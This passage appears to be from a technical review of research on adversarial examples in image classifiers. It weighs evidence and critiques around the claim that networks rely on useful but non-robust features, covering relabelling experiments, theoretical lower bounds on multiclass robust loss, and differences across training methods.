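Mouton and colleagues also change the adversary. In the 2019 definition, the adversary picks the worst perturbation for each feature separately, whereas theirs attacks the network. A fragile feature to which the network gives little weight may change little under this attack and count as robust. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the network that contains it, and their definition is generally more lenient.

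Their experiment doesn't test individual features against this definition. It uses five collections from MedMNIST, a set of small medical images that includes tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained a convolutional network on each collection and kept the training images that it classified correctly. For each of these images, they drew a random target class, changed the image by up to 4/255 in max norm over 100 attack steps until the network gave that class, and relabeled the image with it. They then trained a second network from scratch on the altered images and new labels, and tested it on the original test images with their original labels.

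All five of these second networks did far better than chance. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on the nine classes of tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, these figures become 0.54 and 0.63. The raw margin over chance is larger for the slides (48 points against 32), but the rescaled score is larger for the X-rays, so how datasets rank by the usefulness of their non-robust features depends on the scale as well as the zero point.

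Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, so that they would rely mainly on robust features. This lowered balanced accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points, for example from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on the retinal scans. On images degraded by blurring, noise, compression and similar changes, the adversarially trained networks usually did better than the ordinary ones, though not on the X-rays. They reached 45.78% on the slides, compared with 24.89% for the ordinary network, and 60.90% on the retinal scans, compared with 27.72%. Under a strong attack with the same budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%, while the others fell to 0.04% or less.

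The results on degraded images suggest that fragile features are a liability even without an adversary, since nobody chose the blur or noise to fool a particular network. Mouton and colleagues note that they tested only artificial degradation, on low-resolution images and with one type of network. Images from another hospital might give a different result.

### Drones and everything else

One-class classification recognises a single class, such as drones, and rejects everything else. The labels are still +1 and −1, so the formulas stay the same. But the negative class has no fixed content, so in operation the classifier will meet objects that were absent from its training data.

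Lau and colleagues therefore measure usefulness and robustness relative to a stated distribution, and vary that distribution. They trained detectors to tell drones from birds, eagles and airliners, then tested them on added objects such as vultures, airships, cranes and jeeps. Each detector had a small trainable part on top of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The three pretrained networks were MobileNetV3, with 3 million parameters, EfficientNetB0, with 5.3 million, and ResNet18, with 11 million. All three detectors became less reliable on cranes and jeeps, which do not fly.

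The choice of negatives matters in much the same way as the grouping. In the example on the line, x is a robust feature for A against B and C. If instead the only other objects are at 9.6 and are as common as A, the adversary can bring the two together, and the robust usefulness of x is −0.5. Whether a one-class feature is robust therefore depends on which negatives are listed, and in practice nobody has the complete list.

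Like Mouton and colleagues, Lau and colleagues built a relabelled dataset. They gave each picture a random label, drone or not, and perturbed it until the detector predicted that label. They then trained new detectors on these pictures and tested them on held-out pictures relabelled and perturbed in the same way. With max-norm budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, the new detectors based on MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 were almost perfect, while the one based on EfficientNetB0 did no better than chance. Lau and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features of one-class classifiers are not always useful, and that neither the size nor the robustness of a network predicts whether they are.

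The budgets make this hard to compare with the 2019 experiments. Lau and colleagues chose them because the usual ones had little effect on their detectors. A budget of 0.25 is 16 times the 4/255 that Mouton and colleagues used. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the adversary turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no function of the picture can be robust, and the perturbations are plainly visible. At 4/255, the order of the detectors changed. All three did better than chance, including the one based on EfficientNetB0, though the other two did worse than before. So non-robust features were useless only at budgets where "non-robust" no longer means sensitive to tiny changes.

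Success on the relabelled test pictures is also a weaker result than success on the original ones, because the relabelled pictures carry perturbations from the same attack and a detector may just learn to recognise the attack's traces. On the original test pictures, every new detector trained with the budget of 0.5 performed at chance, including the two that had been almost perfect on the relabelled ones. The 2019 definition measures usefulness on the original data, so by that definition the large perturbations contained nothing useful in any of the three cases. Performance on the original pictures improved as the budget shrank.

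### The best possible many-class classifier

The extensions so far start from features. Another approach, used in the previous section, is to ask what the best any classifier can do against a given adversary is. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) answer this for any finite dataset with any number of classes in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*. Their classifiers may choose a class at random, with some probability for each class.

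Let q_v be the probability of the correct answer on example v after the worst perturbation. If an adversary can move several examples of different classes to one point, the classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among their labels there, so their values of q cannot add up to more than 1. Dai and colleagues prove that there are no other constraints, apart from q being non-negative. The best robust accuracy is therefore the largest value of

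Σ p_v · q_v

that satisfies all these constraints, where p_v is the share of the data at example v. Standard software can solve such a problem exactly if the dataset is small enough.

With two classes, every constraint involves a single example or a pair. A third class adds constraints on triples, which do not follow from the constraints on pairs. Suppose three examples, one from each of three equally common classes, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. An adversary with an L2 budget of ε can bring two of them together if the sides are at most 2ε long, but can bring all three together only if the sides are at most √3·ε, about 1.73ε.

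With sides of 1.8ε, only pairs can meet. Setting every q to 1/2 satisfies the constraints and gives the best robust accuracy, 1/2. With sides of 1.7ε, all three can meet and the three values of q add up to at most 1. The best accuracy is therefore 1/3, even though the same pairs of examples conflict in both triangles. When the classes are not equally common, the best accuracy in the smaller triangle is the share of the most common class. In the larger triangle, it is that share or 1/2, whichever is greater.

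The larger triangle also shows that comparing classes two at a time can miss robust information. For any two of its classes, no feature has positive robust usefulness, and the best robust accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. But on all three classes, a classifier can reach 50% robust accuracy, while guessing is right a third of the time. The classifier rules out the one label that could not have led to the point it sees and picks at random between the other two.

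A classifier that must give a definite answer at each point cannot match this, because any two corners of the triangle conflict. It can protect only one corner, so its robust accuracy is 1/3. Dai and colleagues show that random answers never help when there are two classes. Tsilivis and Kempe's definition takes the highest score as the answer, so it would find no feature in the larger triangle that beats guessing under attack.

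Triangles of this kind cannot occur with a max-norm budget. The inputs within reach of an example then form a box with sides parallel to the axes, and if every two of several such boxes overlap, they all share a point. The conflicts between pairs of examples therefore determine all the others. The losses for pairs of classes still do not determine the overall loss, whatever the norm. Consider two datasets, each with two pictures from each of three classes:

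- In the first, a picture of A conflicts with one of B, the other picture of B with one of C, and the other picture of C with the other one of A.
- In the second, one picture from each class can reach a common point, and the other three pictures conflict with nothing.

In both datasets, any two classes have one conflict among their four pictures, so the best possible loss for each pair is 1/4. Over all six pictures, however, the best possible loss is 3/6 for the first dataset and 2/6 for the second. The pairwise losses depend on how many pictures conflict but not on whether the same picture conflicts with both other classes. Dai and colleagues use the pairwise losses to derive a lower bound on the overall loss, and this bound is 1/4 for both datasets. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they found the bound quick to compute but much too low.

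García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) reached the same structure independently in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. They prove that an optimal attack never needs to combine more than K examples at one point, where K is the number of classes, but for large K this still leaves too many combinations to check. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, bound the error from ignoring large combinations. If one ignores combinations of more than two classes, each combination of three in the optimal attack adds at most half of its mass to the error. For the smaller triangle the mass is 1/3, so the bound is 1/6, exactly the difference between 1/2 and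 1/3.

Conflicting triples seem to matter little in image datasets at commonly used budgets. For CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues counted about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting groups of four, and including them did not change the computed bound. On tasks with three classes, the triples mattered only when the optimal loss was above 0.4.

Trained networks are far from these limits. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network could not get its loss much below 0.6, where guessing gives 0.67, at a budget for which the optimal loss was almost zero. This gap between the trained and optimal losses was much larger than earlier researchers had found for two classes. But the optimal loss, like the distances between classes, was calculated for a finite set of pictures and may be higher for the full distribution.

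These bounds are on the share of errors, but most networks are trained on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extend the transport approach to cross-entropy and other losses, and obtain sharper lower bounds for networks trained on them. The choice of loss affects which classifier is best. When the loss is the share of errors, a classifier for A, B and C on the line can always answer B at the points that both B and C can reach, and still achieve the best possible loss of 1/3. Under cross-entropy, always answering B there gives an infinite loss, because C gets zero probability. The best classifier gives B and C a probability of 1/2 each at 0.25, where the two can meet, and its average loss is ⅔ · ln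 2, about 0.46.

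## What the relabelling experiments show without a definition

Ilyas and colleagues rest their main claim on experiments, and describing the central one doesn't require defining a feature. It tests whether tiny perturbations, computed to fool one network, contain enough information to teach another network to classify ordinary pictures.

### The procedure

The experiment has six steps:

1. Train a network on correctly labelled pictures in the usual way. This is the source network.
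2. Give each training picture a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list, so that every cat becomes a deer.
3. Change the picture in 100 small steps that lower the source network's loss for the target class, keeping the total change within an L2 distance of 0.5.
4. Replace the picture's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
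6. Test the new network on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each number by about 2.3 of its 255 steps. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs of animals into nine groups, with a budget of 3. The new networks reached these accuracies on ordinary test pictures:

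| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing is 10% accurate on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately, the new networks reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with fixed ones, so they had not just adapted to quirks of the usual test images.

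The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, or 58% of the pictures if every class contributes equally many. The accuracy therefore mostly reflects how well the network classifies dogs. But the new network could not have learned to guess "dog" from the label frequencies. With random targets, every label is about equally common, and with fixed targets, the most common label is the one the dogs were moved to.

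The result also holds when the new network and the source network have different designs. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50. When trained normally, the designs that had learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks use similar fragile signals.

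### Why mixtures would have failed the test

Goh found that the definition allows mixtures of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one. Such mixtures cannot explain the accuracy with fixed targets, as the three coordinates from the section on linear features show. There, x₁ is the label plus noise with standard deviation 1, x₂ is 0.1 times the label plus noise with standard deviation 0.05, x₃ is pure noise with standard deviation 0.01, and the L2 budget is 0.2. With two labels, the fixed target t is always the opposite of the true label y.

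Suppose the source network is the maximum-likelihood classifier, with weights 1, 40 and 0. The attack uses nearly its whole budget to change x₂ from 0.1·y to 0.1·t. In the relabelled data, x₂ is therefore related to the new label exactly as it was to the old one, while x₁ is negatively correlated with the new label. The best classifier for these data has weights of about −1, 40 and 0. It is 91% accurate on clean data, although all its training labels were wrong.

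Suppose the source network relies on the mixture x₁ + 10·x₃. The attack moves x₃ by 0.2 towards the target and barely changes x₁ and x₂. In the relabelled data, x₃ predicts the new label almost perfectly, and the best weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ are about −1, −40 and 1,990. But on clean data x₃ is pure noise, and the negative weights on x₁ and x₂ favour the wrong label, so the classifier's accuracy is 40%, which is worse than guessing.

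Engstrom and colleagues make this argument in words. If the source network's fragile features were all mixtures, the argument implies that accuracy with ten classes would be below 10%, but the measured accuracy was 43.7%. The experiment therefore distinguishes two cases that the definition treats as the same. It shows that some of what the attack changes is useful by itself, though the source network may also use mixtures.

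### Robust features that leak into the labels

With random targets, another explanation involves no fragile signal. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that the adversary can change by only 0.1. After random relabelling, the label times the feature averages zero, and an attack towards the assigned label raises that average to 0.1. The correlation is weak but has the right sign, so a new network can learn from it that positive values mean "cat", even though the feature is robust. With fixed targets and two labels, the average starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong label.

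In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect by training a new linear classifier whose only features were the ten outputs of a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. The new classifier got 23.5% of ordinary test pictures right when trained on the random-target pictures and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-target pictures. The second result is below chance, as expected if robust features point to the wrong class. Goh calls 23.5% a weak lower bound because robust features from a deep network might leak more.

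Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet figure. The new network reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, so leakage could account for more of the result than that comparison suggests. However, Goh's features are robust only for an L2 budget of 0.25, and the attack on the training pictures had twice that budget, so it may have been able to reverse some of these features. Goh also had to write two new versions of the definition to apply it to ten classes. One requires a robust usefulness of at least zero for at least one class. The other requires that the feature come from a model whose predictions stay the same near at least 80% of test pictures.

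In a control experiment that needs no such definition, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained source network, whose perturbations should contain few fragile signals. The new networks reached 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones, close to Goh's two figures. With fixed targets, the new network agreed with the shifted labels on 65.5% of test pictures, so it had learned those labels, such as "deer" for cats.

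Leakage explains part of the accuracy with random targets but not the accuracy with fixed targets. Goh accepts that the fixed-target result is better supported and that fragile features plausibly account for most of that accuracy.

### Perturbations that teach the wrong lesson

Nakkiran showed that some perturbations fool a network without teaching another one anything about the correct labels. The method uses the attacked network f, a ResNet18, and ten more ResNet18s, f₁ to f₁₀, that start from different random weights. A standard targeted attack looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises f's loss for the target class t. Nakkiran's attack minimises

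L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where y is the correct class. The added term rewards pictures that the ten other networks still classify correctly, so the attack has to use weaknesses that f does not share with them.

With a max-norm budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled f in 98.6% of attempts but a freshly trained network in 0.8%. Standard perturbations fooled a fresh network in 52.1%. With an L2 budget of 2.5, these perturbations fooled a fresh network in 1.7% of attempts, and standard perturbations did so in 82.5%. Nakkiran then built fixed-target training sets from both kinds of perturbation. The table compares the results with those of Ilyas and colleagues and gives the new network's agreement with the correct labels and with the shifted labels it trained on.

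| Perturbations in the fixed-target set | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard attack, L2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained source network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, max-norm budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, L2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
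| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, max-norm budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new networks in the last two rows learned to tell the ten classes apart but assigned them the wrong labels. The added term may have helped them, because a picture that ten networks confidently classify as a cat can contain more evidence of a cat than the original did. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Standard perturbations gave 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, and non-transferring perturbations gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

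Nakkiran concludes that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how one finds them. Standard attacks follow the gradient towards the target class, and that gradient tends to point towards real properties of the class. For example, planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that turns a dog into a plane might make the picture bluer. The task with all-white and all-black pictures supports the same conclusion, because its data have no natural fragile direction and a network still became fragile by fitting wrong labels. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found several wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR too, and adversarially trained networks did not fit some of them. But they also report that removing wrong labels does not by itself make networks robust.

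Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They distinguish two possible kinds of fragility. A network may give weight to something that does not help on new pictures, which better training would fix, or the attack may reverse signals that do help. If only the first kind existed, networks trained on relabelled pictures would not generalise. Their thesis therefore requires only that networks can learn to generalise from some perturbations, however many others do not allow this. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transfer between networks nor allow such learning, which fits their plot of the two properties for different network designs.

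This reply is a sound defence of the existence claim, but another part of it is weaker. Engstrom and colleagues point out that their new network agreed more often with the correct labels than with the shifted ones, 43.7% against 16.2%, and they take this as a sign that the network preferred fragile signals to robust ones. Under Nakkiran's standard max-norm attack the order is reversed, 23.7% against 40.4%, so the preference is not a fixed property of CIFAR-10. The two experiments differ in the norm, the budget, the network design and the number of attack steps, and it is unclear which of these matters.

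### Learning from the source network

The new network might learn what the source network has learned, whether or not the perturbations contain features of the data. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbing any pictures. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, which gave it a test accuracy of 63.1%. Wallace then used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it labelled incorrectly. A new network trained only on these pictures and their incorrect labels classified 49.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

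In another of Wallace's experiments, a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy labelled photographs of clothing, so that a dress might be given the label "8". A new network trained only on these labelled photographs reached 91.04% accuracy on digits. Wallace calls both cases a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs, and argues that the relabelling experiment is a special case of it.

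Engstrom and colleagues agree in part. They argue that because their result holds across network designs, the new network cannot be copying the source network's weights and can only be learning the same features, as they claim. They also point to Nakkiran's experiment, in which a new network learns almost nothing correct from altered pictures, even though the pictures' labels match the source network's predictions just as well as labels from standard attacks do. Agreement with the source network is therefore not enough to explain the result.

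That counters the idea that any set of consistent labels would work. It doesn't refute Wallace's broader point, because the source network learned from correct labels and all of the new network's information about the correct classes came through it. The experiment also shows that part of this information fits into a change too small to see.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a network trained on perturbed and relabelled pictures, with all the pictures of cats removed. It still recognised ordinary cats, so it must have learned the class from other objects perturbed towards "cat". It tended to classify ordinary frogs as trucks, the class that the attack had assigned to frogs, because it relied on the visible content when there was not enough fragile evidence for the right class.

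There is also a geometric explanation that does without useful fragile features. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) treats ordinary pictures as points on a sheet, with a direction off the sheet in which they do not vary. Call that direction height, and suppose that there are two classes, cats and guacamole:

1. The source network's boundary runs close to the sheet, a distance ε below each cat and ε above each picture of guacamole. Being above the boundary means "cat".
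2. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each picture of guacamole up by 2ε. Each picture then gets the other label.
3. The new network puts its boundary ε below the pictures now labelled "cat" and ε above those now labelled "guacamole". The boundary is therefore at height ε over the original guacamole and at −ε under the original cats.
4. An ordinary cat, at height 0, is above this boundary, and ordinary guacamole is below it. The new network classifies both correctly.

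Height is zero for every ordinary picture, so it has no usefulness in the 2019 sense. If this account is right, a network can pass the relabelling test by using a direction that carries no information about ordinary pictures. The account requires the new network's boundary to bend so that it stays within ε of its training pictures, because a flat boundary at height 0 would run through all the ordinary ones. The account would also have to explain why Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool the source network equally well, teach the new network the shifted labels. Still, it is a reason not to read the 43.7% as a direct measurement of usefulness.

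### Trained networks in place of features

The relabelling experiment can be run without specifying a feature class, but interpreting its result requires one. Ilyas and colleagues formally aim for a random-target set in which the average of label times feature is positive for every feature that is useful but non-robust on the original data, and about zero for every other feature.

As with the robustified set, no dataset can meet this aim if all functions count as features. A robust useful feature f then has a non-robust twin that equals it with probability one on both the clean and the perturbed pictures. The two therefore have the same average on the new set, but the aim requires a positive average for the twin and zero for f.

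In a footnote, Ilyas and colleagues say that they only approximate the condition, using trained models "to simulate access to robust and non-robust features". In practice, then, a fragile feature is something that a normally trained network responds to and an adversarially trained one does not, and it is useful if a new network can learn from it. Each of these networks favours some features over others, so changing how the new network learns could change which features count as useful.

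Li and colleagues tested this with their definition of a feature as a filter g that turns one picture into another. For a training method T, they train an encoder, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, on the filtered pictures:

f_T = the encoder f that minimises E[ L_T( f(g(x)), y ) ]

They then fit a linear classifier p, called a linear probe, to the encoder's outputs. The usefulness of the filter for method T is the probe's accuracy:

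U(g, T) = max over p of P( p(f_T(x)) = y )

A method's relative usefulness is its accuracy with filtered pictures divided by its accuracy with unfiltered pictures. The cross-method usefulness is the lowest relative usefulness among the four methods. Using the ratio prevents a method from having the lowest score only because it does badly on all pictures.

The four include ordinary training with labels and three self-supervised methods, in which the encoder learns without labels. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise.

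With labels alone, robust and non-robust features look about equally useful on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues take relative figures of 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones from the 2019 experiments. Their cross-method scores, which also count self-supervised methods, are 0.791 and 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the cross-method scores are 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, much like the meaningless marks an attacker can plant in training data.

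Their non-robust pictures come from the activation-matching procedure behind the robustified set, not from relabelling. The procedure is run with a normally trained network, and each picture is kept within an L2 distance of 0.5 of an unrelated starting picture. Each one therefore looks like its starting picture but has the label of the picture it was matched to. Training without labels does little to make an encoder represent a change too faint to see when the picture also contains a whole visible scene. The probe must then predict the label from a scene unrelated to it. Low accuracy in this test shows that these methods fail to capture the fragile signal, but not that the signal is missing or fails to predict the label.

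The reverse experiment supports the view that fragile signals depend on the learner. Li and colleagues also built non-robust CIFAR-10 pictures from self-supervised networks, using each method's own objective and starting from random noise. New networks trained on these pictures by each method reached these accuracies:

| Source of the non-robust pictures | Trained with labels | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
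|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked images | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each method learned most from its own pictures, though for masked images the lead over contrastive learning was tiny. Similarly, adversarial examples made for one network trained with labels usually fooled networks of other designs trained with labels, but rarely fooled networks trained by a different method, even when the design was the same.

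The difference between methods is a matter of degree, however. Attacks on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simplified attack, which pushes the encoder's output for a picture away from its original value, lowered it to 33.20%, and an attack on the classification loss itself lowered it to 0.78%. Attacks with more similar objectives shared more of the fragile signals.

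The robust features also depend on the learner. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on their robustified pictures gave 85.40% clean accuracy and 48.20% accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.25. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy was 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for the adversarially trained network that supplied the features. Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy at 0.5 was 19.49% when the training pictures were randomly flipped and cropped, but 8.24% when they were not. Encoders trained without labels on robustified pictures had hardly any robustness under a strong max-norm attack of 4/255.

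### Sorting attacks by what other networks see

Crawford and colleagues' ensemble measure quantifies the difference between the standard perturbations and Nakkiran's, with values near zero for adversarial bugs. The group applied it to attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained in three ways, including sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1.

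| Max-norm budget | Normal training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

For a normally trained network, weak attacks mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones almost always change what the other networks detect. Crawford and colleagues explain this by the size of the change required. The smallest L2 change that altered data features averaged 0.38 for a normally trained network and 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. The relabelling experiment's budget of 0.5 is a little above the average for the normally trained network.

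These shares describe what a particular attack finds rather than how many weaknesses exist, and the share of bugs would be very different if attackers preferred them. At 8/255, only 0.2% of the successful standard attacks were bugs, but Nakkiran's attack succeeded in 98.6% of attempts at the same budget with perturbations that almost never transferred.

Sharpness-aware minimisation reduces the number of bugs without making the data features more robust, since the smallest change that altered those features was again 0.38 on average. Other researchers had suggested that it teaches more robust features, like a mild form of adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues conclude that it protects mainly against bugs, which lie in places where the loss changes sharply.

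Crawford and colleagues also used the measure to ask why networks trained on robustified pictures are less robust than adversarially trained ones. In their replication, robust accuracy at a max-norm budget of 8/255 was 2.0% with robustified pictures and 61.6% with adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks changed data features, so missing protection against bugs does not explain the gap. Another set of pictures, built from the activations of the network trained on robustified pictures, looked like the non-robust set. They argue that robust features can be assembled from many fragile ones, so a dataset cannot force a network to use the robust version. In their view, the way a network processes the input, not the data alone, defines its features.

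The measure sorts attacks by how a few networks respond, so it depends on the same kind of choice. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and data features to lie on a continuum, and the threshold of 0.1 is one convenient place to divide it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, use a pair of networks to find fragile signals in pictures that nobody has attacked. They compared a normal ResNet-50 with a robust (adversarially trained) one on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. The normal network alone was right on 5,002 pictures, which they attribute to helpful fragile cues. The robust network alone was right on 2,140, and they argue that fragile cues misled the normal one. Removing fine detail from these 2,140 pictures raised the normal network's accuracy on them from 0% to 31.8%.

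The 0% results from how the pictures were selected, so any change that altered the network's answers could only raise it. Two normal networks trained separately also disagree on some pictures, so disagreement alone does not identify a fragile cue. The transplant test is better evidence about the detail itself. When Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a misclassified picture onto another picture, the second picture received the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the pictures from the group, but others took their place, so the group's size hardly changed. Whether a picture belongs to the group therefore depends on the networks and the exact crop as well as the picture.

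### Defining features by what learners pick up

These experiments suggest an operational definition that is relative to a source network, an attack with a budget, and a family of learners. The perturbations exploit useful fragile features if learners from the family, trained on the relabelled pictures, classify ordinary pictures better than chance.

This definition avoids several problems of the 2019 one. Twins make no difference, because no training procedure finds isolated points of probability zero. With fixed targets, mixtures fail the test, and leakage lowers the learner's accuracy. Since the result is an accuracy, the definition applies to ten classes as easily as to two, and nothing needs to be centred or scaled. Perturbations can also fail the test, as Nakkiran's do, whereas under the original definition every vulnerable classifier relies on a non-robust feature.

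The test applies to a whole set of perturbations, so it cannot show how many features the set contains, what they are or how much each contributes. An accuracy of 43.7% could come from one strong signal or many weak ones. The formal definition at least assigns a number to each function.

A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one. If no learner in the family does better than guessing, a larger training set or another design might still succeed. The formal definition has the opposite weakness, because it counts functions that nobody could learn.

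The biggest drawback is that the family of learners now plays the role of the feature class. CIFAR-10 has useful fragile features if we admit only networks trained with labels, but few if a signal must work for every training method. We cannot settle which family to use by looking at the images, but we can report how the result changes with the family. The result holds across network designs, on a separately collected test set and, in work by Mouton and colleagues, on medical scans instead of photographs. It mostly does not hold for networks trained without labels.

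Agreement among network designs is weaker evidence than it seems that vulnerability comes from the data. Networks trained with labels on the same pictures may agree because they share preferences that come from the training method. Varying both the training method and the design separates the two explanations better, provided that the test gives each method a fair chance to detect a faint signal.
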